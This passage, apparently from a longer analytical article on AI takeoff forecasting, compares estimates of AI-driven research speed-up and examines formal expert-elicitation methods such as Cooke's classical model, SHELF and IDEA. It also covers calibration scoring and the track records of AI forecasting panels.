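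OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, from the same month, announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that can do well-defined research tasks a skilled researcher would need a few days to finish, with people still setting the priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks still needed human intervention. The research intern goal is a milestone in AI capability, and estimating a speed-up from it would require further assumptions.

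### Errors and different quantities

The figures range from a slowdown to a 13-fold gain, largely because they measure different things.

| Source | What the figure describes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| METR's 2025 trial, developers' belief | Speed on assigned tasks | 1.25 times |
| METR's 2025 trial, measured | Speed on assigned tasks | 0.84 times |
| METR, survey | Value of work, March 2026 | 2 times |
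| METR, transcripts | Time saved on tasks done with AI | 1.5 to 13 times |
| Anthropic, survey on Mythos Preview | "Productivity uplift" over no AI | About 4 times |
| Greenblatt | Serial acceleration of Anthropic's staff | 1.55 times |
| Kwa | Serial acceleration of Anthropic's researchers, from coding alone | About 2.5 times |
| Anthropic, estimate for Mythos Preview | Overall AI progress | Less than 2 times |

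Only the first two rows show a proven error. A 13-fold saving on some tasks is consistent with twice the value overall, and a fourfold gain in productivity is consistent with less than twice the progress.

Greenblatt and Kwa, however, do disagree. They estimated nearly the same quantity at the same company a few months apart. Code output was growing quickly, but its growth between the two estimates probably explains only part of the gap. If anything, Kwa's figure should be the lower one, because it excludes help with work other than coding. The two estimates are compatible if researchers used to spend less than half their time coding, or if much of the new code has little value.

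Whether Anthropic's staff were wrong depends on the wording of a question that outsiders haven't seen. Their estimate of 4 could be accurate if they meant how much longer their current work would take without AI, but it is well above both outside estimates if they meant a serial acceleration. Dividing 4 by 1.5, the overestimate in METR's trial, gives about 2.7, which is close to Kwa's figure. This is suggestive at best, because the correction comes from other people using much older AI.

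The difference is considerable for a takeoff model. With Greenblatt's formula, a speed-up of 1.55 makes overall progress 1.18 times as fast, Kwa's 2.5 makes it 1.44 times as fast, and a speed-up of 4 makes it 1.75 times as fast. All three results are below Anthropic's threshold of 2.

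## Would formal methods of expert elicitation give more reliable inputs?

Expert elicitation means getting numerical judgements from knowledgeable people by a stated procedure. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission first tried to standardise it in a 1975 study of reactor safety, and found that its experts disagreed widely. Engineers and statisticians have since developed procedures for testing and combining these judgements, and researchers use them to study volcanoes, food poisoning and ice sheets. The takeoff panels followed none of these procedures in full. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, call informal methods "simply unscientific". A formal procedure would have corrected several of the panels' faults, but it would have helped least with the quantities that are most important to a takeoff model.

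### Three procedures

Roger Cooke's classical model tests experts before relying on them. The analyst writes target questions about the quantities the study needs, and seed questions from the same field. The analyst knows the seed answers or will soon learn them, but the experts don't know them. For every question, each expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile. The analyst compares the experts' seed answers with the true values and weights each expert based on the result. The final estimate for each target question is the weighted average of the experts' distributions. The analyst also scores the weighted average on the seed questions to see whether it does better than equal weighting.

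In the Sheffield framework, SHELF, a facilitator helps a group agree on a distribution. Each expert first makes a private judgement, for example by dividing the possible values into four ranges that seem equally likely. The experts then compare and discuss their judgements, but they don't have to give up their personal opinions. *Expert knowledge elicitation with SHELF* (O'Hagan, 2023) describes the group's task as finding what a "rational impartial observer" would believe, meaning someone who had heard the whole discussion and had no stake in it.

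In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), experts make private estimates and give their reasons, see and discuss one another's answers, and then privately revise their own. They don't need to agree. The analyst averages the revised estimates, with equal or performance-based weights. In the older Delphi method, experts also share their reasons and revise their estimates, but the process may take more rounds and is meant to bring them toward consensus.

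A discussion would have helped with AI 2027's question about the current progress multiplier, where Lifland suspected that some respondents had confused labour with progress. Under IDEA, they could have discovered the confusion and corrected their own answers. IDEA would also have given everyone a second chance to answer, whereas Anthropic followed up only with the staff whose answers implied a higher risk.

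Discussion can make people's errors more alike. The classical model avoids this by keeping experts apart, but then an analyst may not notice that someone has misread a question. Hanea and colleagues knew of no experiment large enough to show which of the three procedures works best. In several IDEA studies, discussion usually improved the group's estimate, and people changed their answers only when they heard good reasons. There is less evidence for SHELF's group distributions. Hanea and colleagues cite one study, with three experts, in which the group's distribution was better than any expert's initial estimate.

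### Panel size and training

Hanea and colleagues report that the usual advice for all three procedures is to use four to ten experts, plus a few extra in case some drop out. With fewer than five, one unusual answer can distort the average, and beyond 12 each new person adds very little. By this standard, panels of five or eight are large enough. A forecaster who wants to know what AI company staff in general believe needs many more people, but these procedures are meant to estimate the quantity itself, using experts whose knowledge and errors differ, so a panel of friends is a poor choice at any size.

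Reputation is also a poor guide for choosing experts. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, cite a review of six panels in which experts' ratings of one another matched experience and publication records, but not performance. Greenblatt and Lifland would rely most on well-informed insiders, who may not be the best estimators. An organiser can check whether an employee understands the term "serial labour acceleration", but an employee who does may still estimate it poorly.

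Training usually covers the procedure, common biases and practice questions with feedback. Hanea and colleagues suggest practice questions from the field and from everyday subjects such as sport or the weather. They cite another guide that describes 20 questions a day as reasonable. Most of this advice comes from practitioners' experience, and nobody has properly tested whether training improves experts' judgements. Training could still catch simple misunderstandings. For instance, before panelists estimate AI's effect on progress, a trainer could ask them what happens when staff work twice as fast but have no more chips, and explain further to anyone who answers that progress must double.

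### How Cooke scores an expert

An expert's 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles divide the possible values into four ranges. If the expert is well calibrated, 5% of true values will fall below the 5th percentile, 45% in each of the two middle ranges and 5% above the 95th. With ten seed questions, about one true value should fall outside the expert's 90% interval.

Suppose that 3, 2, 2 and 3 true values fall in the four ranges, so that six of the ten are outside the interval. The analyst measures how far these shares are from the expected ones:

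divergence = sum of s × ln(s/p)

Here, s is the observed share of true values in a range and p is the expected share. The two outer ranges each contribute 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.05), or 0.54, and the two middle ones each contribute 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.45), or −0.16. The total is 0.75. Multiplying by twice the number of questions gives 15.0, which the analyst compares with a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. A well-calibrated expert would do this badly or worse about 0.2% of the time, so the calibration score is 0.002.

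| True values in the four ranges | What went wrong | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 4, 1 | Almost nothing | 0.83 |
| 0, 5, 5, 0 | Intervals possibly too wide | 0.55 |
| 3, 2, 2, 3 | Intervals much too narrow | 0.002 |
| 0, 10, 0, 0 | Every median too high | 0.001 |

The last expert in the table gave 90% intervals that contained every true value but still scored worst. Employees who consistently overestimate AI's benefits could show the same pattern, even if their ranges are wide.

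A ten-question test can expose severe overconfidence but hardly penalises wide intervals. The classical model therefore also scores experts on information, which is higher when their distributions are more concentrated. The analyst multiplies the calibration and information scores. Calibration matters far more, because it varies between experts by several orders of magnitude, while information typically varies by a factor of about three. Even with three times the information score of the expert in the second row, the overconfident expert in the third row would get only 1% of the combined weight. The analyst usually looks for the cut-off that gives the best combined result and ignores everyone below it.

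A study of the North American Great Lakes shows how much weighting experts by performance can change a panel's results. Nine experts estimated what fishing and other benefits of the lakes would be worth if ships had never brought in invasive species. Like estimating the progress multiplier, this meant comparing the real world with a hypothetical one. The 13 seed questions asked about fish catches, spending on sport fishing and similar figures for 2006 that government agencies had not yet published. The experts' calibration scores ranged from 0.45 to around a billionth, and two experts received all the weight. The combined distribution from those two scored 0.93, compared with 0.044 for an equal average of all nine. The two methods gave similar median estimates of the damage, but the 90% intervals from the equal average were about a third wider.

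### Overconfidence, and the case for weighting

Experts are often severely miscalibrated. Colson and Cooke examined 33 studies from 2006 to 2015, in which about 320 experts each answered 7 to 17 seed questions. Only 87 experts had a calibration score above 0.05, and more than half scored below 0.005. A fifth of the panels had no expert above 0.05. These were specialists answering questions about their own fields, so forecasters have little reason to assume that AI researchers' intervals are reliable without a test.

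Most takeoff panelists gave no intervals that could be tested. The ranges in AI 2027 mostly reflect Kokotajlo and Lifland's own uncertainty, and nobody has scored their intervals on seed questions either.

Weighting experts by performance gave a better combined score than equal weights in 31 of the 33 studies. But that comparison uses the same seed questions to set the weights and to judge the result, which favours performance weighting. Robert Clemen raised this objection in 2008 and left out one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights from the others, and checked how well the weighted panel predicted the missing answer. Performance weighting did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Other researchers used a similar test and found a significant advantage for performance weighting across 28 studies, but no significant difference when they extended the test to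 40.

Cooke replied that leaving out one question is unfair to performance weighting, because it raises the weight of experts who did badly on that question. In his example, one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of landing heads and another gives it 20%. If the coin lands heads and tails equally often, both deserve the same weight, and their average prediction is 50%. Removing one tail from the record makes the first expert look four times as good as the second, so the weighted panel gives the missing tail only a 32% chance. Repeating this for ten tosses makes the panel's probability for the actual results about 100 times too low.

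Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, therefore set the weights with 80% of the seed questions and tested them on the other 20%, for every possible split. Performance weighting did better in 26 of the 33 studies. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, extended the test to 49 studies, and performance weighting did better in 42. If the methods were equally good, the chance of a result at least this strong would be less than one in five million.

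The advantage of performance weighting comes from narrower intervals. On the held-out questions, performance-weighted panels were slightly less well calibrated than equally weighted ones (average scores of 0.43 and 0.54), but their distributions were considerably more informative. Cooke co-wrote these evaluations of his own method, though the data are public. When Bolger and Rowe criticised the classical model, he complained in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015) that they had ignored those data.

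Cooke and colleagues also tested whether the best experts had just been lucky. They randomly shuffled answers among the members of each panel and found that performance varied much more within the real panels than luck would produce. Some people are better than their colleagues at judging uncertainty, at least on questions like the seed questions.

Asking experts for distributions helps even when all experts are weighted equally. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The average of their median estimates was 533, and the true number was 200. The median of their averaged distributions was close to 200. Across 570 predictions, averaging experts' medians typically produced errors 1.46 times as large as averaging their distributions with equal weights, and 1.65 times as large as averaging them with performance weights.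 Takeoff forecasters might gain less from switching to distributions, because they have mostly used medians or geometric means, which already limit the influence of very high answers.

How an analyst combines the intervals matters too. If one expert's 90% interval is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, averaging the endpoints gives 5 to 6, a range that both experts consider very unlikely. Averaging the distributions keeps both possibilities. In the 33 studies, averaging the percentiles produced calibration scores below 0.05 in 18 cases, while an equal average of the distributions did so in only one. For their main results, Karger and colleagues instead took the median of each percentile. Colson and Cooke cite research showing that this works well if the experts are well calibrated and independent, and less well than averages otherwise.

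### Track records in AI forecasting

Large AI forecasting projects already use parts of these methods. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months making forecasts, exchanging reasons and revising their answers, much as in a Delphi study. Some of their questions matched inputs to Epoch AI's model of when we will have transformative AI, meaning AI that makes the world economy grow by more than 15% in a year. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute ran the model with the tournament's median forecasts in place of Epoch's defaults.

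| Quantity | Epoch AI | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly improvement in algorithmic efficiency | 1.6 to 4.5 times | 1.2 to 1.6 times | 1.4 to 1.7 times |
| Cost of the largest training run | $60 million (2023) | $35 million (2024) | $60 million (2024) |
| Yearly growth in that cost | 34% to 91% | 6% to 11% | 6% to 20% |
| Median arrival of transformative AI in Epoch's model | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |

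Epoch published its figures after the tournament had closed, so it could use newer research. Its estimate for 2023 was already well above the superforecasters' median for 2024. The forecasts of algorithmic progress look too low as well. Cunningham and colleagues now assume that efficiency triples every year, which is well above the top of either group's range.

That comparison isn't entirely fair, because the tournament covered only how efficiently AI could learn to classify images in ImageNet, a standard test set. Some forecasters expected little progress there because nobody seemed to be working on it any more. They could have been right about ImageNet and still have given a misleading input for AI as a whole. Hadshar also inferred the ranges for yearly growth from forecasts for different years, so those ranges don't show how uncertain the forecasters were about the growth rate itself.

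The algorithmic forecasts bear on one takeoff parameter, r, the returns to research effort. If research effort triples every year, as Cunningham and colleagues also assume, the superforecasters' range implies an r between about 0.2 and 0.4, the experts' range implies 0.3 to 0.5, and Epoch's implies 0.4 to 1.4. Software progress alone could therefore produce an accelerating takeoff at some values in Epoch's range, but not at any value in either tournament group's range.

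Formally eliciting each input doesn't guarantee that the panel will accept the output. The tournament's forecasters did not believe the dates that Epoch's model produced from their answers. With the superforecasters' inputs, the model gave a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but when asked directly, they gave a median of 3.75%. For the experts, the figures were 65% and 16%. The model's other inputs were Epoch's, which may explain much of the difference. But the takeoff panels had a similar problem, since multiplying their estimates of separate gains produced a much larger speed-up than they gave when asked for the total.

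The LEAP survey has since collected regular forecasts from 339 experts. For quantities such as benchmark scores, it asks for a 25th, a 50th and a 75th percentile, so the Forecasting Research Institute can eventually check how often the truth falls within the experts' ranges. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the first surveys, the median expert expected AI to score 75% by 2030 on the three easier tiers of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Only 23% of the experts gave a median forecast of 90% or higher.

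By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version of the hardest tier, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* The institute concluded in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

Experts can underestimate what AI will be able to do and overestimate how much it helps people at work. The economists and machine-learning experts who predicted a large time saving in METR's 2025 trial made the second error. A takeoff model needs estimates of both, so a poor record on benchmarks doesn't justify raising every estimate of AI's effects, or show whether a progress multiplier should be raised or lowered.

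The first three LEAP surveys covered general AI progress, science, and the adoption and social effects of AI, not how research would respond to a shortage of compute. METR's trial is more relevant because it measured current uplift, but only for individual developers. These track records give a little evidence about r and today's uplift. They don't test estimates of the value of research taste, how much research would slow with a tenth of the compute, or the multiplier after full automation.

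### Seed questions for takeoff

AI companies have the material for better tests. Colson and Cooke recommend basing seed questions on unpublished data, forthcoming reports or new analyses of existing data. They warn against general-knowledge questions, because experts do no better on those than other people. Hanea and colleagues add that seed questions should have the same format as the target questions and require the same kind of thinking. The table lists some possible seed questions.

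| Possible seed question | Parameter it bears on | What it would leave untested |
|---|---|---|
| How much did an unpublished training method improve a model at ten times the scale of the first test? | Research taste | Taste beyond that of the best human |
| How many experiments did a team finish in the quarter after it lost half its chips? | Slowdown with less compute | A workforce that thinks 30 times as fast |
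| How long will a sample of projects take next quarter, compared with the last? | Trend in current uplift | Uplift from an automated coder |
| What will a forthcoming randomised trial of AI tools find? | Current uplift | Progress of a whole company |

A panel would need about ten such questions, the most common number in the 33 studies. The answers would have to be unknown to every panelist, which is hard to ensure when colleagues talk to one another. Staff from several companies would make the panel more diverse, but no company is likely to show its unpublished results to a rival's employees. An outside evaluator could solve this by collecting the seed data in confidence and publishing only the scores and the combined estimates. The evaluator should also choose the questions, since a company could pick ones that its most optimistic staff would answer well.

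Experts' predictions about past transfers of compute are easy to score, but the scores are hard to interpret because companies probably take chips from the projects they consider least promising, or from teams that can manage without them. An expert may correctly predict that such a team will finish 90% of its planned work, but that doesn't mean the whole company would lose only 10% if it had half the compute. Randomly chosen transfers would make much better seed questions, and their results would also measure part of what the panel is supposed to estimate.

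Even imperfect seed questions could reveal an error that all the panelists share, which their answers to the target questions can't reveal. Weighting the panelists differently would not fix the error, because they all share it, but the forecaster would know not to trust the panel's intervals.

### Why a good score might not carry over

Performance weighting assumes that people who do well on the seed questions will also do well on the target questions. Researchers can rarely check this, because they ask experts mainly about things nobody can observe. True values later became available for the target questions in only two of the 45 older studies in Cooke's database, and in none of the 33 newer ones by 2018. The tests that favour performance weighting use experts' performance on some seed questions to predict performance on others, so they don't show that the skill extends to a different kind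 of question.

A good score on today's questions may be only weak evidence that an expert's takeoff forecasts are accurate. Suppose one expert reasons from the Cobb-Douglas function compared earlier and another from the CES function. If asked how fast research would go with half the compute, the first would say 71% of its normal speed and the second 70%. No realistic seed question could distinguish them, so they would receive nearly the same weight, no matter how much their forecasts for full automation differed.

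Colson and Cooke write that expert judgement suits quantities that someone could measure in theory but not in practice, such as how toxic a new substance is to humans, where studies of other animals offer some guidance. How much research would slow down with a tenth of today's compute fits this description well, but the research taste of an AI far above the best human does not, because there are no related measurements in that range for experts to learn from. Kwa pointed out that full automation could also change how research works.

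Weighting might make the forecast worse. In 13 of the 33 studies, one expert received all the weight when analysts set weights separately for each question. If that happened in a takeoff panel, the forecast would depend on one person's idea of automated research, and that person would have been chosen for knowing how present-day research works. The combined interval would probably also become narrower, even though the seed questions had provided no evidence about automated research.

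A forecaster could limit this risk by using performance weights only for present-day quantities, such as current uplift or the effect of losing half the chips. For other quantities, the forecaster could report the estimates separately, which Hanea and colleagues say some analysts prefer when experts belong to different schools of thought. The forecaster could run a takeoff model once with the assumptions of people who think compute will hold research back, and once with those of people who think better research taste can make up for limited compute. The gap between the two forecasts would show how much the result depends on this disagreement, which a single average would hide.
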